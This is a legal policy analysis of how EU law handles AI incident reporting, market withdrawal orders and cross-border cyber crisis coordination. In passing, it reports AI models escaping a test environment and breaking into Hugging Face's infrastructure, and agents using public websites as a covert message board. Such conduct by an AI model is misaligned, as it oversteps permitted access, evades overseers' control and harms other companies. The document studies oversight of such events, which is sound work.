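It is harder to say whether providers must report incidents with models they have not released. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that models reached real companies' systems during tests. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend.

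*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident under the AI Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but a company may report an incident out of caution, so its report does not settle what the law requires.

The argument against a duty to report starts with the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes such activities from the whole Act. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that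 companies have placed on the EU market. On this reading, Article 55 does not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before its release, regardless of how much damage it causes.

This reading could have excluded much of the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

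Several passages support that view. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and Recital 115 also mentions development. The Code covers the "entire model lifecycle", including the period before release.

Another argument comes from Recital 97, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises. A model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid the Act just by keeping such a model in-house.

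Neither side's argument is conclusive. The references to development do not prove that Article 55 covers unreleased models, since they could mean only that a provider must consider how it trained a model that is now on sale. If a model does not meet the definition in Article 3(63), Article 55 does not apply to it. The Code cannot fill this gap, because it also relies on the Act's definitions.

The argument from Recital 97 is stronger, but it covers only models already in use, not those still being tested. It also depends on where the company uses them. The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for the provider's own use "in the Union". An American company could argue that a model used only by its engineers in California was never put into service in the Union, even if it later damages a server in Paris.

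The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act describes such testing as something done to gather reliable data, which suggests a planned exercise. A test that accidentally spills over into other companies' systems may therefore not count as real-world testing, although one could argue that it does.

Under the text, there is therefore a good case that a company must report serious incidents with an unreleased model if it already uses the model in its daily work in Europe. If the model has only ever been in tests, the better reading is probably that the company need not report them, unless a model already on the market was also involved. This result is uncomfortable because a model that has not finished its safety tests is more likely to behave dangerously.

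The incident must also involve one of the four harms. A break-in at another company does not clearly fit any of them. It might infringe fundamental rights if it exposed many people's personal data, or seriously harm property if it destroyed something valuable. An incident in which a model entered a company's systems, looked around and left would probably do neither, even if the model was already on sale.

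### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Act does not use the term, and the duty to report applies only after at least one of the four harms in Article 3(49) has occurred.

In 2026, OpenAI sent the Commission a serious incident report about an event that probably fell below this threshold. Its agents had used several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, checked the event against the four harms and found that only harm to property was arguable. The Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report, but did not disclose when it arrived or which article it came under (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

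Hennis suggests that the Code's statement on wrongdoing made it easier for OpenAI to report. That is plausible, but Reuters had already made the episode public, which may have mattered more. Either way, the AI Office cannot rely on companies to volunteer such reports.

The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks. A near miss can also be grounds for a signatory to review its safety framework or update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies releasing a model. The signatory must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, so the AI Office could learn of a near miss without anyone reporting an incident.

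This route is too slow for an emergency. The company has to update its Model Report only if the near miss seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable, and it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. The five days begin only once the update is complete. If a model nearly shut down a power grid, the AI Office might not read about it until the following month.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

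The AI Office can also receive warnings from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who support its work on general-purpose models. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, according to Uuk. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

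An alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name the provider's point of contact. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. Under the 2025 implementing rules, at least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

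The panel does not have to wait for harm before issuing an alert, so an alert could cover a near miss or a theft of weights that a provider had no clear duty to report. The panel also does not need the provider's cooperation, which makes alerts valuable when a company has not signed the Code. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model still applies, so an alert about a model that has only been in testing would meet the same objection as an incident report.

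After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate the model, but it must first inform the AI Board, so member states' governments would learn of the experts' concerns. Article 55 does not require this step when a provider files its own report. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 allows the Commission to act without requiring it to.

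Alerts are better suited to risks that build up over weeks than to a fast-moving emergency. To issue one, the panel's experts need evidence, a written justification and a majority vote, and they have no deadline. They may also know less than the provider. An independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw could take it to the panel, but the panel is unlikely to learn of a flaw if the only evidence is in a company's internal logs.

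### Criteria tested on real incidents

Nobody has published a test of how well the Code's own deadlines and categories work in practice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, where they looked for the points at which the eight criteria mentioned earlier failed. They chose incidents to cover the Code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

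They started with 27 possible factors, reduced them to eight criteria and arranged them in a flowchart. For each incident, they asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation and, if so, at which step and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details of the incidents to see which changes would alter the result.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with the help of AI | Escalate |
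| Mass production of sexual deepfakes without consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from conversations with AI | Escalate |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Poisoning of a model's data by several agents | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Misaligned strategy by an autonomous agent | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
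| Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| Failure to pass on a credible warning | Discard |

"Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, and "alert" means that countries should share information or offer support. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as the espionage campaign, but less well for harms that accumulate. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might rate only two or three on the five-point severity scale, below the four needed for escalation. The incident qualified only because one criterion lets assessors combine incidents with the same root cause.

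Even then, the result depended on judgement, because neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level four in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. The people who designed the criteria also assessed the incidents themselves, and ten incidents are too few to show how often the method would fail.

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in the AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Both laws mostly require harm to have occurred already, and both treat each incident separately. Some thresholds are hard to apply. For example, a developer cannot easily tell from its data whether someone has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The laws are also written as if each incident has a beginning and an end.

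The Code only partly addresses these problems. It lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is already serious. Financial firms in the EU, by contrast, must count together computer failures that have the same root cause. These firms' reporting thresholds are also easier to check, and include effects in two or more member states, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and more than 100,000 affected clients.

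For harms without a clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues propose a method that banks use for fraud. Banks expect a certain level of loss and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. An AI company could likewise track how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis and alert the authorities if the rate rose abnormally. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI measures "risk factors" for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so the AI Office could not currently combine their figures.

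## Who can order an AI system or model off the market

When a report shows that an AI product is harming people, the power to order it off the market belongs to national market surveillance authorities for most AI systems, and to the Commission for general-purpose models and some systems. EU-CyCLONe and the Council can help governments act together in a crisis, but neither can give a company an order.

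If a hospital's triage software runs on another company's model, for example, a national authority can ban the software, but only the Commission can ban the model. The Commission could lawfully ban a model across the Union within a day, but if other countries dispute a national authority's ban on a system, about seven months could pass before the rest of the Union has to follow it.

### A national order against an AI system

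Suppose that in 2028 the emergency-call software described earlier again ranks heart attacks as minor complaints, and the Portuguese authority wants to stop it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means taking it back from the organisations that use it or disabling it there. The company must make the correction everywhere in the Union, so a Portuguese order could solve the problem in all four countries if the company cooperates.

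The later steps apply to companies that resist. The time limits below come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, and from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance (EUR-Lex, 2024).

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the system | National authority | No limit |
| Hearing before an order | Company | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent |
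| Correction, withdrawal or recall | Company | Up to 15 working days; the authority may allow less |
| Provisional national ban, and notice to the Commission and other states | National authority | "Without undue delay" |
| Objections to the ban | Other national authorities or the Commission | 3 months, or 30 days for a practice that the Act prohibits |
| Decision on a disputed ban | Commission | 6 months from the notice, or 60 days for a prohibited practice |

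If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the Portuguese ban as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the software too. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified. If it agrees with Portugal, every member state must restrict the software; otherwise, Portugal must lift the ban. The hearing, the correction period and the Commission's six months add up to about seven months, not counting the evaluation. The ban remains in force in Portugal during that time. Other countries may impose their own bans, but the law doesn't clearly require them to.

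An authority can move much faster when health or safety makes an order urgent. The general regulation then lets it skip the hearing, as long as it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the order. Under Article 19 of that regulation, it must have a product withdrawn or recalled if the product presents a serious risk that nothing else would remove. It must then alert the Commission immediately through RAPEX, the rapid alert system for dangerous products. Portugal could therefore ban the software within a day or so, once it had assessed the risk. The other 26 countries would find out quickly, but each would still have to make its own decision.

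Before December 2027 the Portuguese authority would be in a weaker position. Article 79 lets it order a correction only if the system breaks the AI Act, and until the postponed high-risk rules apply, there are few rules it could break beyond the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules. Article 82 allows action against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if they are high-risk, so it would not help yet either. The authority would probably have to rely on Article 19 of the general regulation, and the company could argue that this regulation does not cover a product whose specific rules do not yet apply.

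Authorities can ask each other for help, but it may not come quickly. If the Portuguese authority needs information that only its Finnish counterpart can obtain, the Finnish authority has up to 30 days to supply it, and can refuse if doing so would substantially impair its own activities. If the two cannot agree on a language, each writes in its own and they arrange translations.

Under Article 74(11) of the AI Act, national authorities or the Commission can also propose a joint investigation into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps coordinate the investigation, which could spare the four countries from each testing the same software. But a joint investigation does not lead to a joint order, and each authority can still ban the software only in its own country.

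### Systems that the AI Office supervises itself

Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the AI Office has been the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model and of those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union also covers systems that one company builds on a model made by another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds because OpenAI builds it on its own model and, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine.

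Because of the exceptions for critical infrastructure and regulated products, many of the AI systems most likely to cause a physical emergency fall under the slower national procedure.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national authority across the whole Union. It can order a recall, make a company preserve its data, and inspect company premises in the EU, with police help if necessary. If a company disobeys, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Office must notify the authority of each country concerned before it restricts a system, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

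National authorities have lost some power in exchange. If Portugal wanted to stop one of these systems, its authority would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. The Omnibus sets no shorter limit for emergencies. Portugal would still supervise the Portuguese hospitals and companies that use the system, but only for compliance with their own duties under the Act.

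### Orders against general-purpose models

National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to escalate: requesting information, evaluating the model and requiring changes. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It sets the deadline, so in an emergency it could ask for an answer within hours.

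**Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model, after consulting the AI Board, if the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators without an open call, which should save time.

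Article 93, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, lets the Commission require three kinds of measure from a provider. The provider can be required to comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk.

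The Commission needs an evaluation before it can make a provider reduce a risk, but the clause on withdrawal does not mention one, even though withdrawal is the most drastic measure. A withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", like any other measure under Article 93. The Commission will probably follow Christoph's escalating sequence in ordinary cases, but the text does not require it to go through every step before ordering a withdrawal.

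The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first and make any resulting promises legally binding. The dialogue would suit a risk that builds up over months, but the Office can skip it in an emergency.

Article 94, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives providers of models the same right to a hearing as other companies. They get at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent.

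**Fines.** The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a withdrawal order as well as for breaking the underlying rules. But it must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine comes too late to stop an incident already under way. The AI Act allows daily penalties for the systems that the AI Office supervises, but not against providers of models. This gap is strange, because a daily penalty is the obvious way to press a company that refuses to switch something off.

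### The fastest lawful stop

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The AI Act itself does not spell out this emergency power. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act by the provider (a prima facie finding). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

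Suppose the AI Office learns on a Tuesday morning that criminals are using a flaw in a widely used model to shut down hospital computers in several countries. Its lawyers conclude that the provider probably breached its duty to reduce systemic risks. Because the case is urgent, the Commission postpones the hearing. Its internal rules allow it to adopt a ban in writing, without a meeting of all the commissioners, and under the EU treaties the ban takes effect as soon as the provider is notified. None of these steps requires a waiting period, so the ban could lawfully apply by Tuesday evening.

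Several days would be a more realistic estimate, because someone has to establish that the model caused the incident and lawyers have to write a decision that will hold up in court.

| Product | Who gives the order | Fastest order covering the whole Union | If the authority holds a hearing first and the company resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Commission | Same day in law, probably several days in practice | At least two weeks |
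| System under the AI Office | AI Office | Same day in law, probably several days in practice | At least two weeks |
| Any other AI system | National authorities | Several days, if all 27 act on the first alert | About four months, or seven if another country objects |

The Commission would have to word its order carefully, because under the implementing regulation time periods start on the working day after the event. If the Commission issued an order on a Friday evening giving a provider 24 hours to comply, the provider could argue that it had until the end of Monday. An order with immediate effect would avoid this.

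A provider could also challenge the emergency power. The AI Act lets the Commission lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a company might argue that interim bans go well beyond that. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, includes the equivalent power in its own text. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the implementing regulation only sets out the urgent procedure. This seems the better argument, though a cautious Commission would cite both provisions. A court challenge would not suspend the ban unless the judges ordered it.

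The need for a prima facie breach is a more serious restriction. If a provider follows every rule but releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, the Commission could not use the interim power and would have to rely on Article 93 alone.

### The limits of a recall

Whether an order works depends on the Commission's leverage over the company. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU. A company with large European sales has good reason to obey. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and the Commission could find it hard to collect a fine from it. An order could also have political consequences. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery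 and hacking* (2026) notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump.

An order to withdraw a model would apply only to the European market. Even if the company complied, attackers elsewhere could keep using the model against European hospitals unless the company chose to shut it down worldwide.

A recall works best when the model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off access. If the provider has published the weights, it can delete the official download but cannot retrieve the copies. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it, taking it out of service or disabling it, but does not define a recall for models. It is unclear what recalling a model with 100,000 downloads would involve. National authorities could order companies to stop using systems built on the model, one at a time, but criminals would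 ignore such orders. The Action Plan expects frontier capabilities to become more accessible as open models improve, so this problem will probably grow.

If an AI system presents a serious risk and nothing else works, authorities can also order internet companies to restrict access to a website that offers it. Articles 91 to 94 do not give the Commission this power for models.

The Act may not apply at all to models that companies have tested but never released, as the previous section explained. In that case there would be nothing on the market to withdraw.

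A ban can also cause harm. If hospitals in ten countries use a model to sort patients or manage beds, switching it off overnight could cause a second emergency. The requirement that measures be appropriate should push the Commission towards narrower ones, such as disabling one feature or stopping new customers from signing up. But the Commission would need to know who depends on the model, and Articles 91 to 94 do not require it to ask national health or energy authorities first. It also does not have to warn each country's AI authority, although the AI Office must do so before it restricts a system.

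In its Action Plan, the Commission promises guidance, due in the last quarter of 2026, on how European organisations can obtain AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance should include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government cuts off access. The plan does not mention that the Commission itself might cut off access, although a hospital would need much the same backup whoever cut it off.

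### Whether the powers are enough

The Commission considers the law sound. The Action Plan describes the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity laws as a "solid framework" that can withstand new threats "if implemented effectively". According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents. Christoph argues persuasively that the Commission's powers over AI models avoid the uneven enforcement that has slowed EU data protection law, because one body enforces the model rules while 27 national authorities apply data protection law.

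Critics doubt that the Commission can use these powers well. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced, with a small unit for the most capable models and few qualified outside evaluators to call on.

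The staff numbers support this criticism. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit just before the powers took effect, and the New York Times put the figure at about 40 in late September. On 31 July, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the Office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled, but the September figure does not show such an increase. They may have joined other units or not yet started, or the 38 may be the existing team.

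Forty people might manage one emergency if they dropped everything else, but they would struggle to handle two at once while also supervising every major developer. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus includes a commitment to "adequate resources" for the AI Office but gives no number. Hiring has been difficult before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported at an earlier stage that the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser.

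The critics' complaint that the law is too slow applies mostly to AI systems, not models. A seven-month dispute over a national ban is useless in an emergency, but the Commission's power over models is about as fast as a legal power can be. The weakness of that power is the evidence it relies on. Uuk reports that The Future Society, Pour Demain and others pointed out in an open letter in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations and to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

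The request for checking capacity is the more important of the two, because the Commission cannot make even a prima facie finding if all the evidence is in the company's logs and nobody in Brussels can interpret it. The Action Plan says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it does not expect Europe to have its own evaluation capacity until 2027.

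The Commission's willingness to order a withdrawal is also uncertain. Christoph treats the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. On AI, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information in late November 2026.

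## EU-CyCLONe and the reporting of cyber incidents

When a software failure stops a hospital or a railway, the organisation that runs the service, rather than the company that made the software, will probably be the first to report it to a public authority. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, gives that organisation 24 hours to send an early warning.

The warning normally goes to a national incident response team (CSIRT). From there, news of a cross-border failure can reach EU-CyCLONe, the network of national cyber crisis authorities. A failure can be reported even if nobody knows that AI caused it or suspects an attack. But it must have compromised data or a digital service, so some AI failures that kill people might never be reported through this system.

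### An early warning, a notification and a final report

NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health care and water. It also covers some others whatever their size, including telecoms companies and any organisation that is its country's only provider of an essential service. Under Article 23, all these organisations must report every "significant" incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

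| Report | Deadline | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the incident | Whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of an intrusion |
| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or authority asks for one | Relevant changes in the situation |
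| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

The final report can therefore arrive almost five weeks after the organisation learned of the incident. If the incident is still ongoing then, the organisation sends a progress report instead and must submit the final report within a month of dealing with it.

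Because NIS2 covers incidents "capable of" causing severe disruption, it is much better suited to early warning than the AI Act, which requires a report only once harm has occurred. That wording also makes the duty to report hard to apply. Ruohonen and colleagues point out that there was no guidance on how to tell which incidents could cause severe disruption. They suspect that tight deadlines and the threat of penalties may lead organisations to report too eagerly. In an emergency, a false alarm usually does less harm than a late one, though a small CSIRT can check only a limited number of reports.

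NIS2 also defines a near miss, which the AI Act does not, and lets organisations report one voluntarily, even if they fall outside the directive. An AI developer that found its agents had nearly broken into a European railway's computers could report this to a CSIRT the same day, without first settling whether the AI Act applied.

The NIS2 directive has no category for AI developers, but a developer may have duties under it if it also provides cloud services, data centres or an online search engine. OpenAI might, since the Commission already treats ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, although NIS2 takes its definition from a different law. Such a company would be under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its main EU establishment or its representative, so it might report an incident to Ireland when the damage was in Portugal.

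Software makers have a similar duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Its reporting rules were due to apply from September 2026. Ruohonen and colleagues explain that a manufacturer must report a severe incident to both a CSIRT and ENISA on much the same deadlines. ENISA then informs EU-CyCLONe if the report is relevant to managing a large-scale incident. It is less clear how the CSIRT or ENISA would warn every organisation that uses the product.

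### Late national laws

NIS2 is a directive, so companies have to follow it only once their country has turned it into national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to do this, and most were late. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 because they had not fully done so. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

In a country without a law implementing NIS2, an operator may still be reporting under rules based on the 2016 directive that NIS2 replaced, which required reports "without undue delay" but set no deadline in hours. If a failure affected one country with such a law and one without, the first country's CSIRT could have a warning within a day while the second country's was still waiting.

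A January 2026 proposal, accompanied by the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), would simplify parts of NIS2. If it becomes law, governments will have to amend laws that some of them passed only recently.

### From one CSIRT to the others

A CSIRT that receives an early warning should reply to the organisation that sent it within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, advice on limiting the damage. If the incident concerns at least two member states, the CSIRT or another national office should inform the other affected countries and ENISA "without undue delay".

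The CSIRTs can also share information through the CSIRTs Network. Its members are the national teams and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. The Commission attends as an observer. If a CSIRT whose country may be affected by an incident asks for help, the others exchange what they know about it. They can also discuss a coordinated response and, "where possible", carry one out.

The Council of the European Union's Cyber Blueprint asks the CSIRTs Network to advise EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale, but it only encourages member states to share information about a significant incident within the networks. This leaves a government some room to keep an embarrassing failure quiet for a day, at least until it is clear that another country is affected. NIS2 also lets governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential national security interests.

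### What EU-CyCLONe does

The members of EU-CyCLONe are the national authorities in charge of managing large cyber incidents. ENISA provides the secretariat for both networks and the tools for exchanging information securely. EU-CyCLONe can invite outsiders as observers, so it could ask an AI company to explain what its model was doing.

The Commission is normally an observer too. It becomes a full member when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers. If an AI failure closed hospitals in two countries, for example, the Commission would take part as a member. Its cyber officials could then bring the AI Office's knowledge of the model into the discussion, if they consulted their colleagues there.

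Article 16 of the European Union's directive gives the network five tasks:

- raising the level of preparedness for large-scale incidents and crises
- developing a shared picture of what is happening
- assessing the consequences and proposing ways to limit them
- coordinating the management of the incident and supporting decisions by politicians
- discussing a country's national response plan, if that country asks

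None of these tasks gives EU-CyCLONe the power to issue orders. It can propose that every hospital disconnect a faulty product, but each government decides whether to tell its hospitals to do so. EU-CyCLONe also cannot make a company restore a service or hand over its logs. NIS2 leaves supervision and enforcement to national authorities.

The directive does not set out working modes for EU-CyCLONe, which adopts its own rules of procedure. In ordinary times, its members exchange information voluntarily and follow the network's standard operating procedures. The network can activate when a serious incident occurs. The CSIRTs Network decides separately whether to activate, so its technicians may start working on an incident before or after EU-CyCLONe's crisis managers activate. ENISA keeps a list of contact details for EU-CyCLONe's officers and executives.

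The country that holds the Council Presidency appears to lead EU-CyCLONe. According to the Digital Security Authority's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), Cyprus led the network during a June 2026 exercise as part of its Presidency. On that basis, Ireland would lead it now and Lithuania from January, so the person in charge during an emergency might have started only a week earlier.

EU-CyCLONe's members do not yet have a common scale of severity, so officials cannot readily compare a "very high" threat in Denmark with a "serious" incident in Portugal. The Council of the European Union has given the network until June 2027 to agree on a scale that reflects, among other things, how many organisations an incident affects and how badly it disrupts services.

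### Incidents without an attacker

Article 6 of NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services accessed through computer systems. The definition applies whatever the cause: an organisation must indicate in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, which would be unnecessary if only attacks counted as incidents.

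Cyber authorities already track ordinary breakdowns. *Situation in cyberspace july 2024* (2024), a monthly review by Estonia's cyber authority, RIA, records that a network disruption took a national health website down for 69 minutes.

Suppose an AI agent maintains the servers of an Austrian hospital company that also treats patients in Slovenia. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, the agent mistakes the patient records for an unused copy and takes them offline. Doctors in both countries can no longer see which drugs their patients are taking, and several emergency departments close. Technicians restore everything by Wednesday.

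This is an incident because the records were unavailable, and the closures make it significant. If the company noticed at once, it must send the Austrian CSIRT an early warning by Tuesday at eight, stating that other countries could be affected, and an incident notification by Thursday at eight. If the Slovenian hospitals belong to a separate company established there, that company must also report to the Slovenian authorities. The incident would probably also count as large-scale, since it has had a significant impact on two member states.

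Under the AI Act, by contrast, it might not be a serious incident, because the disruption was reversible and server maintenance is not an obvious high-risk use. The argument that it met the definition would be strong only if a patient had died or suffered serious harm.

The early warning would not have to mention AI. NIS2 does not require the company to name the likely cause until the final report, so in theory EU-CyCLONe could manage the incident for a month without learning that an AI agent had started it. The technicians would probably work it out much sooner. But if the same agent was running in fifty other hospitals, even a day's delay could do serious harm, and adding a question about AI to the early warning form would take almost no effort.

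The emergency-call software described earlier presents the opposite problem. It stays online, records each call correctly and gives dispatchers a ranking within seconds, and nobody steals or alters the data. But it ranks heart attacks as minor complaints, and people in four countries die waiting for an ambulance.

These deaths would make the failure a serious incident under the AI Act, but it may not count as an incident at all under NIS2. A lawyer could argue that a wrong ranking compromises the "integrity" of the data or the service. The directive does not define the word, which in computer security usually means that nothing has improperly changed or corrupted the data. The argument would be strong if the faulty update had corrupted the stored calls, but if the model produced a wrong ranking from accurate data, NIS2 probably does not apply. The ambulance services would then have no duty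 to warn their CSIRTs, and EU-CyCLONe might hear of the deaths from the news.

Many of the harms people associate with AI, including biased decisions and conversations that worsen a mental illness, are of this second kind. Cyber authorities would have little help to offer with most of them. Faulty emergency-call software is an exception, because hospitals and ambulance services in several countries would need to coordinate quickly, which is what EU-CyCLONe is for.

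### The threshold for a large-scale incident

Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that EU law implicitly equates a cyber crisis with a large-scale cybersecurity incident, which is one that overwhelms a member state or significantly affects at least two. They find this definition strict in one respect, since a government may reasonably feel that it is in a crisis well before an incident exhausts its capacity or harms a second country.

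The Blueprint adopted by the Council treats a crisis as a stage beyond an incident. But it is only a recommendation, and under NIS2 EU-CyCLONe can start work before there is a crisis. That is sensible, because in the first hours of an AI failure nobody will know how far it will spread.

NIS2 contains no separate duty to report large-scale incidents. Ruohonen and colleagues reason that any large-scale incident must also be significant, so the ordinary reporting deadlines apply. An individual hospital could hardly judge whether an incident had exceeded its country's capacity to respond, so someone has to combine the reports. Ruohonen and colleagues found no clear account of who does the technical analysis at EU level, because official documents mention many bodies.

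### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The outage is the closest Europe has come to a real test of a failure without an attacker. *Following July's CrowdStrike outage* (2024), an article by the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists government services and emergency operations among those affected.

CrowdStrike published a fix within hours. But as the Czech cyber authority NÚKIB (2024) explained, technicians had to start each affected computer in safe mode and repair it by hand, which made the outage much longer. Similarly, an AI company could withdraw a faulty model within minutes, but if the model had already changed settings on customers' machines, undoing the damage could still take days.

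The effects differed greatly between countries. NÚKIB called the impact in the Czech Republic mild. In Estonia, where few organisations use the CrowdStrike product, RIA knew of only two affected companies and of check-in problems for Ryanair flights at Tallinn airport. One of the companies, an energy company, lost its internal systems and customer service for a few hours but kept producing energy. A European duty officer who called Tallinn first would have underestimated the event, which is a good argument for a network that collects reports from every country.

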